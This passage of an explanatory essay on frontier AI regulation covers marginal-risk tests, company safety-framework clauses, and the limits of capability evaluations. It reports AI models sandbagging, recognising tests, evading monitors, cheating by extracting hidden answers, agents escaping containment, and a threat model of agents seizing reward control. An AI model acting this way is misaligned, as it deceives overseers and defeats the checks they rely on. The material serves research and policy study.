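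Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI released the models. The researchers hadn't given the other open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become and overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. But they measured marginal risk only by test scores, some of which had margins of error several points wide. Those scores also don't measure how easily a model can be retrained and run, which might matter to an attacker.

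The study doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model passed one test and failed the other, because gpt-oss passed both. An open model might exceed the High threshold but be no more dangerous than one anyone could already download. A regulator with a fixed limit would block that model, while one that looked only at marginal risk would allow it.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets them save work by comparing a new model with a reference model. The developer judges separately for each risk whether the new model is "similarly safe or safer".

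The reference model must have been found acceptable under the Code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, so it will usually be one of the developer's own. The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm and has no other reason to think it is materially riskier. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

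If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test it for that risk. Suppose Model 1 is the reference. Model 2 wouldn't qualify for cyberattack risk, because it finds 45 hidden flaws while Model 1 finds 30. Mini, the small version, probably would, because it finds only 2.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

Companies have also used comparison to reserve the right to weaken their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

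OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements in response, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

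Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar only in an extreme emergency, and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent measures had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the new policy, Anthropic can decline to pause because a competitor is close behind, even if that competitor has equivalent safeguards.

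Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September but kept a provision allowing weaker security when other public models are as capable and less secure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked the company down for letting risk relative to competitors justify deployment. Meta's 2025 framework defined its critical threshold by whether a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading of that definition, two equally dangerous models could each fall below the threshold, because an attacker without one could use the other.

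These clauses rest on the same reasoning as the Model 1 example. If a thief can use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on Model 2 won't protect the bank. But to rely on this reasoning, the developer would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and companies don't publish all their safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections without being sure it needed them.

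The thief would also have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily, and having both models would have to be no more useful to him than having one. Williams and colleagues think this last condition is unlikely to hold, because one model may be strong where the other is weak. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model gives bad medical advice, a second model that does the same harms additional users. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both roughly doubles the risk.

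*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the whole idea with the example of a badly run laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post objects to letting such a laboratory excuse itself by pointing to others. A 1% monthly chance amounts to an 11% chance each year. If ten equally careless laboratories already exist, the yearly chance of a pandemic is 70%, and the new laboratory raises it to 73%. Judged by this increase, it seems to add about 3 percentage points of risk instead of 11, although it is run just as badly.

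Williams and colleagues make a similar point using asbestos. Suppose someone works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer partly guards against this. If every company made and kept that promise, they couldn't keep undercutting one another, but they could all end up only slightly more careful than the worst of them.

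### The choice of baseline

The result of a marginal test can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a $2 billion break-in is 0.2% without any AI, 1% with Model 1, 1.4% with the best rival to Model 2, and 1.5% with Model 2. Model 2 then adds 1.3 percentage points compared with a world without AI, 0.5 compared with Model 1, and 0.1 compared with the rival. If the regulator allowed each release to add up to 1 point, Model 2 would fail against the first baseline and pass against the other two.

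The rival model is the right baseline for judging whether blocking Model 2 would make anyone safer this year. To judge how much risk the industry has created so far, the right baseline is the world without AI. The developer's last model is the easiest to test because the developer has full access to it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of companies' safety policies, found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

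*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies may compare their systems with those they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. It also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### How small increases add up

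The most serious problem with comparing each model to the last is that the baseline rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially.

Suppose each release may add 10% to the risk of the one before. If the first model carries risk $R_0$, then after $n$ more releases the risk is

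$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.1^n$$

If each release is 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, since $1.1^8$ is about 2.14. Starting from Model 2's yearly risk of 1.5 in 100, Model 10's would be 3.2 in 100, yet its developer could truthfully say each time that the new model was only slightly riskier than the old one. Under a fixed limit of 2 in 100, Model 6 would have been the first to fail.

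Competition can make risk grow much faster. If five developers each release two models a year, and each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, risk can grow 2.6-fold in one year.

Tests may also fail to detect the individual steps. Suppose the number of hidden flaws that a model finds rises by 10% with each release, and testers use a new set of 100 flaws each time. Model 2 finds 45 and Model 3 finds 49 or 50, a difference that could easily be chance. By the usual statistical test, none of the first seven increases would be significant, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant increase" each time, even though the model would by then find about 88.

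The total won't necessarily grow this fast, because many releases would add less than the limit allows and defences improve too. If banks use Model 2 to repair their software, Model 3 has fewer flaws to find. Kapoor and colleagues included a step on future defences for this reason. But if defences fall behind, a regulator can't stop the total from rising under a rule that covers only the latest increase.

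### Fixed baselines and total caps

One solution is to fix the baseline at a particular date or state of the world. Companies already do this for some risks. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. If every release must stay within 10% of the same baseline risk, the eighth has the same risk limit as the first.

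In practice, these baselines set only the level at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's clause about rivals still lets it lower the safeguards it requires at that level. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time. In 2030, a comparison with 2021 will still show how much AI has added since then, but not whether withholding one more model would help.

Wallace and colleagues suggest checking absolute risk as well as marginal risk when releasing open models, so that a series of small increases doesn't reach High or Critical. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. A regulator doing the same would keep a fixed limit and compare models below it with those already available, perhaps to decide which need the most testing. The limit would block a model that exceeds it but is no more dangerous than what anyone can already get, which is the strongest case for judging by marginal risk alone.

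A total cap would limit the combined risk from all models. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, observe that society accepts risk from all companies collectively, while discussion of risk management tends to focus on one company at a time. The risk budget they describe applies to a single system, whose developer could choose any mix of safeguards that brought the risk down to an acceptable level. None of the company clauses that Williams and colleagues reproduce caps the total risk.

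To run such a cap, a regulator would need comparable estimates from every developer, including those abroad, and a way to divide the allowance. If the cap were 4 in 100 a year and existing models used 3, Model 2, which would add 1.5, couldn't be released until somebody withdrew a model or made one safer. Its developer could make room by retiring Model 1, which would free 1 point. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't make room by retiring it, because people would still have their copies, so each open release would use up part of the allowance more or less permanently.

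## The case against resting the decision on such a proof

A fixed limit, a comparison with rival models and a total cap all need a risk estimate that a regulator can trust before release. Two groups of critics doubt that anyone can supply one. The first would stop developers from building certain systems at all, while the second would let most releases go ahead and put the effort into defences, liability and monitoring.

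### Systems that nobody can safely test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) argue against building long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. A system told to maximise a company's profits over ten years, and free to act on its own plans, would fit this definition, but Model 2, which writes code on request, hardly does.

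Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning. If people reward such an agent for good work and sometimes withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive to take control of the reward from them when it can. Cohen explained this more fully in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He described an agent that is at least as good as people at understanding how the world works, gathers information whenever that is worth the effort, and can experiment easily. Such an agent will consider the possibility that the surest way to a high reward is to control whatever delivers it. Once it had that control, it could gain only by making interruption less likely. The chance of interruption never reaches zero, and spending more energy would always lower it further, so Cohen thinks human extinction is a likely side effect. He stressed that this applies only to agents that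 fit this description, and only if a takeover is possible.

In the same interview he called the chatbots of the time weak reinforcement learners, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, so current systems are probably closer to his category.

A regulator could test directly whether such an agent would escape by giving it a real opportunity, but if the agent took it, the test would have caused the disaster. It is safer to offer a fake opportunity in a sealed environment. However, an agent that recognizes the fake has every reason to behave well, since only agents that pass get released. *Position* (2025), a later paper on regulating AI agents, points out that people do much the same in job interviews. Cohen added that the fake might work for years, and produce hundreds of papers, without showing how the first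 agent able to recognize it would behave.

Developers have already had a mild version of the first problem. In 2026 Scientific American described several evaluations that spilled into the real world. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, and staff at Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring probably would have limited the damage, but it is less reassuring when a test is meant to find out whether an agent can defeat the people monitoring it.

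Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to control the resources needed to build them. Cohen suggested setting the threshold by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating how much computing it would take to train one that had them. Developers could build anything below that threshold. They could also build pure imitators of human behaviour, which he expects to be roughly as competent as humans however good the imitation gets.

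He accepted that the rule would catch some harmless systems, and wanted governments to relax it once researchers could verify that a planner was safe. They might verify this from an agent's design instead of from tests. He has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and values only the reward it gets before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from changing the world outside. He conceded that this design would be inconvenient for some business uses.

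### Assumptions a developer would have to declare

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a similar conclusion by examining the tests that companies already run. They argue that a capability evaluation can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but never a maximum. In one case, a model could exploit 5% of software flaws of a common type, and new scaffolding raised that to 71%.

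They think testing for misuse could work in principle. A thief can use only the abilities he can draw out of Model 2, so the testers have to be better at drawing them out than he is. They can also have advantages he lacks, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests are good enough, especially against hackers working for a government. But an AI agent acting on its own may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at drawing them out. Training it on worked examples, the usual remedy for a model that holds back, can't reveal skills that no human has, because there are no examples to train on.

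Companies also use tests to predict what their next model will do. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find a precursor. But the dangerous ability might appear before the next scheduled test, or at the same time as the precursor if the same change in training produced both.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a rule that responds to these doubts. A developer would have to publish the assumptions behind its evaluations, justify each one, and let outside experts review the justifications. Some of the assumptions, about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation, match premises in the inability argument for Mini. Others concern forecasts, and for these the developer would have to show that the precursor appears before the dangerous capability, that the gap between them is long enough for a test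 to fall within it, and that its staff are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms. Development would stop if tests showed too high a chance of danger, or if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart say that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, particularly for systems that act autonomously. So although they don't propose a ban, a regulator who applied their rule strictly would come close to imposing one on the most capable systems. Barnett and Thiergart would keep evaluations, give outside auditors the same access as the developer's staff, and set halting thresholds well below the level thought to be dangerous. They also admit that they don't have an adequate answer to what should replace evaluations as the main safeguard.

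### Confidence in place of proof

Advocates of a safety requirement can reply that it doesn't have to demand certainty. The FDA approves medicines without knowing that they will never kill anyone. A regulator can ask for a degree of confidence, and a test may raise confidence without proving that the system is safe.

Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a new agent is dangerous, meaning that it would escape if it could. They offer it a fake opportunity, and it declines. Assume a safe agent always declines, and let $q$ be the chance that a dangerous agent sees through the test and declines too. The chance that this agent is dangerous is now

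$$\frac{0.1 \times q}{0.1 \times q + 0.9}$$

If a dangerous agent sees through the test one time in five ($q = 0.2$), passing the test lowers the risk from 10% to about 2%. If it always sees through the test, the risk stays at 10%. Cohen argues, in effect, that $q$ approaches 1 as agents become more capable. It is also hard to measure $q$, because an agent that recognises tests may hide that it does.

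The reply is therefore stronger for misuse, where testers can compare their skill with an attacker's, than for capable planners. How much confidence to demand also depends on what could go wrong. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors set the evidence they require according to how severe and how reversible errors would be, and what alternatives exist. A 2% risk might be acceptable in an agent that could lose a customer's money, but not in one that could take over a power grid.

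For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want experts to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability", which is short of certainty. Cohen would lift the ban once somebody could verify a planner's safety. Their remaining disagreement with advocates of safety cases is over whether any developer could reach the necessary confidence for such a system now. If none could, a strict requirement would have the same effect as a ban.

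### Safety outside the model

The other critics think the requirement applies to the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, for most kinds of misuse, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Model 2 has the same problem, since a request to look for flaws in payment software may read the same whether it comes from the bank or from a thief. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help spread disinformation, because misleading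 posts can consist entirely of true statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that such posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

Narayanan and Kapoor would place most defences at the target of an attack, an approach often called resilience. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Testers would take it as given that criminals can misuse any model, and would try to learn which attacks it makes possible so that defenders can prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work because a developer is better off not knowing the results. If it built the best possible hacking system from its own model, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

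They limit the claim mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for content that is harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

The phishing example seems stronger than their other main example, biological weapons. They argue that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping a terrorist. That may be true, but a model that refused only the most dangerous questions could still make the terrorist's work harder, and few legitimate users would miss those answers.

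### Doubts about licences and audits

Even if developers could prove safety, someone would have to check the proof. In the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that a licensing agency could do this well. Approval tests work best when they copy how people use a product, as crash tests copy common collisions. A general-purpose model isn't tied to a particular use when its training ends, so it is unclear what a test should copy.

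Developers also update their models often. Requiring a new licence for every update would delay urgent security fixes, but requiring none could soon leave the licence covering a model quite unlike the one the agency examined. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices agree some future changes in advance, but not changes to where or on whom the device is used. That limit would be a problem for general-purpose models, because people constantly use them in different settings.

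The agency would also have to compete with companies for experts, and foreign developers could evade it. Licensing may even miss the source of the danger. In a widely reported study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that it could do more good than licensing to investigate laboratories that are outside the gene-synthesis industry's own consortium and might be willing to make dangerous strains of influenza.

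Audits raise some of the same problems. New York City passed a law requiring companies to audit hiring software for bias, then delayed enforcing it twice because so many people commented or asked what the audits involved. This happened even though American law had dealt with discrimination in hiring for decades, so a first audit of catastrophic risk would probably go less smoothly.

Some of these doubts matter less for a rule that covers only a few large developers. The regulator wouldn't face thousands of applications, at least until smaller models caught up, which Guha and colleagues expect. But it would still lack a suitable test, because the largest developers make the most general models.

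### Capture and competitiveness

A licence also favours companies that can afford to get one. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.1 billion to bring a new drug to market, and warn that expensive AI licences could leave advanced AI in the hands of a few large firms. Those firms might not object, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023. Guha and colleagues think licensing is particularly susceptible to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests.

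In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and technology executives to plan government reviews of new models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that companies would be helping to design the reviews of their own models. But she wanted more testing, both before and after deployment, by independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding. The risk that companies will capture the process is a reason to be careful about who does the checking, but it isn't limited to licensing, since companies can also lobby over disclosure rules.

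Other critics think that demanding proof under uncertainty does too much harm. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that this approach can distort priorities, protect established companies and stifle innovation. It argues instead for rules for particular applications. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on frontier models because of a related concern, that it might get in the way of American leadership in AI. The order that replaced it in June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and ruled out reading it as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

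How much a requirement would reduce competitiveness depends largely on how long it delayed each model. The 30-day review that Hassabis proposed would shorten a company's lead only slightly, while ten months, the FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary drug, might erase it. A ban on capable planners would reduce competitiveness even more if other countries kept building them. To deal with this, Cohen suggested treaties and restrictions on other countries' access to the necessary resources.

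### What they would have instead

Critics in this second group mostly want to find out about harm quickly, limit it, and make somebody pay for the damage. Guha and colleagues would start with adverse event reports, like those the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration collect. Officials would look for patterns in the reports and write rules to address them. Guha and colleagues would also add outside audits and protect the auditors' independence, for example by paying them from a common pool. They would not create a single AI regulator, since at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI.

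Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. Misuse is easier to catch afterwards than to refuse on the spot, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes the attack itself. But Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that developers had published little evidence of how well their monitoring worked.

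Liability would give developers a financial reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the cost when people misuse their models, but say that the law has no way to enforce this and that nobody has a good account of how to divide the responsibility. Cohen would ban some systems outright, and for the rest he defended California's SB 1047, a liability bill aimed at AI systems that caused mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage. He argued that companies that thought such harm impossible had little to fear from the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

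A developer can't pay more than it has, which weakens its incentive to prevent the largest harms, such as a pandemic, whose victims no company could compensate. If Model 2's developer has only $500 million, its expected loss from a $2 billion theft is $7.5 million a year instead of $30 million, so it has less reason to pay for safeguards.

### Harms that nobody can take back

Liability and incident reports suit harms that somebody can stop or repair. If Model 2 starts writing faulty code for customers of the developer's own website, the developer can switch it off the same day and compensate them. But if a model helped someone make a disease, the disease would keep spreading after the developer withdrew the model. The developer also couldn't easily recall an agent that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

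A developer can't take back a model once its weights are public. Suppose the developer publishes Model 2's weights, and a month later someone finds a way to make it carry out an entire bank break-in. The developer can publish a safer version, but the thief will keep the old one, and he can train away its refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Barnett and Thiergart point out that open or leaked weights put attackers on essentially the same footing as evaluators, so the evaluators lose the advantage that made their results useful.

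Guha and colleagues reply that openness helps people find and fix problems. They cite OSS-Fuzz, which has identified more than 30,000 issues by scanning open-source software. That works because the people who run the software want the repairs, but a thief with a copy of Model 2 doesn't want them. Cohen accepted that researchers learn from open models, but said some things are better studied in a lab than in the wild.

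Defences outside the model still work after an open release. The bank can repair its payment software whether or not the thief has the weights. But a large organisation may need months to make such repairs, and a small hospital may need longer, while the thief can download the model in hours.

None of this justifies demanding proof for every open model. Nobody could recall Mini either once its weights were public, but it is too weak to help a thief much. The case for proof before release is strongest when a model could contribute to severe harm, nobody could withdraw it, and the people it threatens haven't had time to prepare.

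## Can testing show that a dangerous capability is absent?

Suppose the developer of Mini, the small version of Model 2, wants to publish Mini's weights. The developer can't enforce safeguards on other people's copies, so it has to rely on the inability argument, with Mini's score of 2 hidden flaws out of 100 as the evidence.

Barnett and Thiergart's point that a test sets a minimum but never a maximum follows from what inability means. A single genuine success proves that a model can do something, but it is unable to only if every way of using it fails, and testers never try them all. If $s(e)$ is the score a model gets with elicitation method $e$, then

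$$\max_{e\,\in\,\text{tried}} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e\,\in\,\text{possible}} s(e)$$

Testers measure the left-hand side, but they can't tell from Mini's score of 2 how far it is from the right-hand side, which the regulator needs to know.

### How hard the testers tried

A tester could badly underestimate a model by leaving out techniques that improve it after training, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such techniques and estimated the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect as each one. The increase was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

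In more recent experiments, researchers deliberately lock away some of a model's abilities, so they know what a good tester ought to find. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) summarises two of them. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on a few good worked examples often restored the locked ability. In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but that on a code-writing task one kind of locked model showed the ability only after fine-tuning. Hunting for flaws in software is more like writing code than answering multiple-choice questions, so Mini's developer shouldn't rely on prompting alone.

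METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a careful testing process. Staff try different scaffolds on a small practice set of tasks, fix failures unrelated to ability, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. They also check whether the model had enough computation to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks, still far less time than users will have.

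### What the tasks leave out

Testers can't have a model commit a real crime, such as robbing a bank, so they use proxy tasks, which can overstate the model's abilities. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

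*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that benchmarks dramatically overstate what models can do in real research work, and that the gap is growing.

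To argue that a model is unable to carry out an attack, developers need test tasks that are easier than the real attack, so if tests overstate ability, a failed test is better evidence of safety. This only helps while models are failing, and how much it helps depends on the harm. A computer can check at once whether an attack on payment software works, which makes hacking the sort of well-defined task that models are best at. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result and not know what went wrong. A model's poor judgement is therefore more reassuring about biological weapons than about hacking. Naam's data also describe ordinary work, whereas a thief can discard ninety failed attempts and use the one that succeeds.

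AI models now pass many written biology tests, and the best outperform experts on benchmarks of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had to put people in a laboratory to find out whether the models gave them real help.

### A trial that could easily have missed the effect

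In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these three tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

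Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that chatbots don't help.

The trial couldn't show that. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial was likely to detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12.3%. So chatbots could have nearly doubled the number of people who finished, and the trial would still probably have found no significant difference. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance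 of detecting that effect would have required about 630 participants.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the chatbot group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, against 55% in the other group, and the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. But it is more useful to a regulator than "no significant difference". With an upper bound of 2.62, the result would be fairly reassuring if the regulator's limit were threefold uplift, but almost no help if the limit were 1.5-fold.

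The estimate also applies only to mid-2025 models used by beginners. Four in ten people in the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figure as a worst case.

### When the model outgrows the test

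METR expresses ability as a length of time. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, roughly of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate $h$ precisely, METR needs a fair number of tasks that the model fails. If the model passes nearly everything, $h$ is longer than the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of results.

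In January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do. By May, it warned that its suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different results, depending on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

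METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. In human working time, the estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks, and the widest interval extends past five years.

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well have been right, but it was a forecast with some supporting evidence, and it didn't give regulators a measured upper limit on the model's capabilities. Counting cheating only as failure also favors the model's safety case. A model that works its way to a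 hidden answer hasn't done the assigned task, but it has shown some skill at gaining access it shouldn't have.

The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks eight times as long in about 11 months, so a new suite that stopped at that length would no longer measure their limits. Somebody also has to establish how long each new task takes a person, which becomes slow and expensive when a task takes several weeks.

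### Recognising the test

A model could also score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To sandbag only on tests, it has to recognise them. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not report how often this occurred. Any rate based on what models write would be a minimum, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

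There are figures for how much awareness of being watched affects detection. Mahran summarises experiments from 2025 in which Li and colleagues prompted models to underperform while another model, acting as a monitor, read their reasoning and answers. When the models didn't know about the monitor, it missed 2% to 6% of the successful attempts. When they did know, it missed 16% to 36%. So the monitor still caught most of them, but awareness made it several times less reliable. (Trying to be covert also made most of the models worse at underperforming.)

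In another 2025 experiment, Tice and colleagues instructed Mistral Large to do its best, but the model also found a note from the developer that gave it a reason to underperform. Its scores fell, but it returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a phrase saying that its answers were being monitored. The experiment tested only one model in one artificial situation, but it shows that a few words about monitoring can change a test result.

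Awareness of being tested also makes good results harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

A model can have a hidden dangerous ability even if it isn't scheming. Its developer might try to remove a dangerous skill but only suppress it, or might deliberately train the model to fool a regulator. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could detect hidden abilities.

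One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, meaning that they scored lower on certain tests than they could have, and the team could unlock their full performance to prove it. The other three were not sandbagging, but two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages partway through an answer. A second team, which didn't know how the first had made the models, had to estimate how likely each one was to be sandbagging, and on which tests. It could compare them with a weak model that it knew was not sandbagging.

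In a practice round with simpler models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked, although the testers missed one sandbagging model. The real contest had two phases.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, catching Oak after a better prompt raised its score on a hacking test by 8 percentage points. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar, the other model that was sandbagging.

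In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 worked answers. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on just one, and the testers raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test, lowered their estimate for it from 93% to 49%, and so failed to identify it as a sandbagger. They classified two of the five models correctly, the same number they would have got right by calling every model a sandbagger.

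After learning the answers, the researchers found that one worked answer from the same test brought out the full performance of both Cedar and Oak. Examples from other tests didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. The same treatment also raised some of the honest models' scores, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less to a regulator than it did to the testers, because a regulator mainly needs to know how capable Mini is and can use the higher score whatever caused the lower one.

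Taylor and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from this result. Both sandbagging models in the main contest came from the same original model, and concealment that researchers train into a model may be easier to undo than concealment that arises on its own. The study also had only one team of testers and ten models, counting the practice round, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

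### What no test of behaviour can rule out

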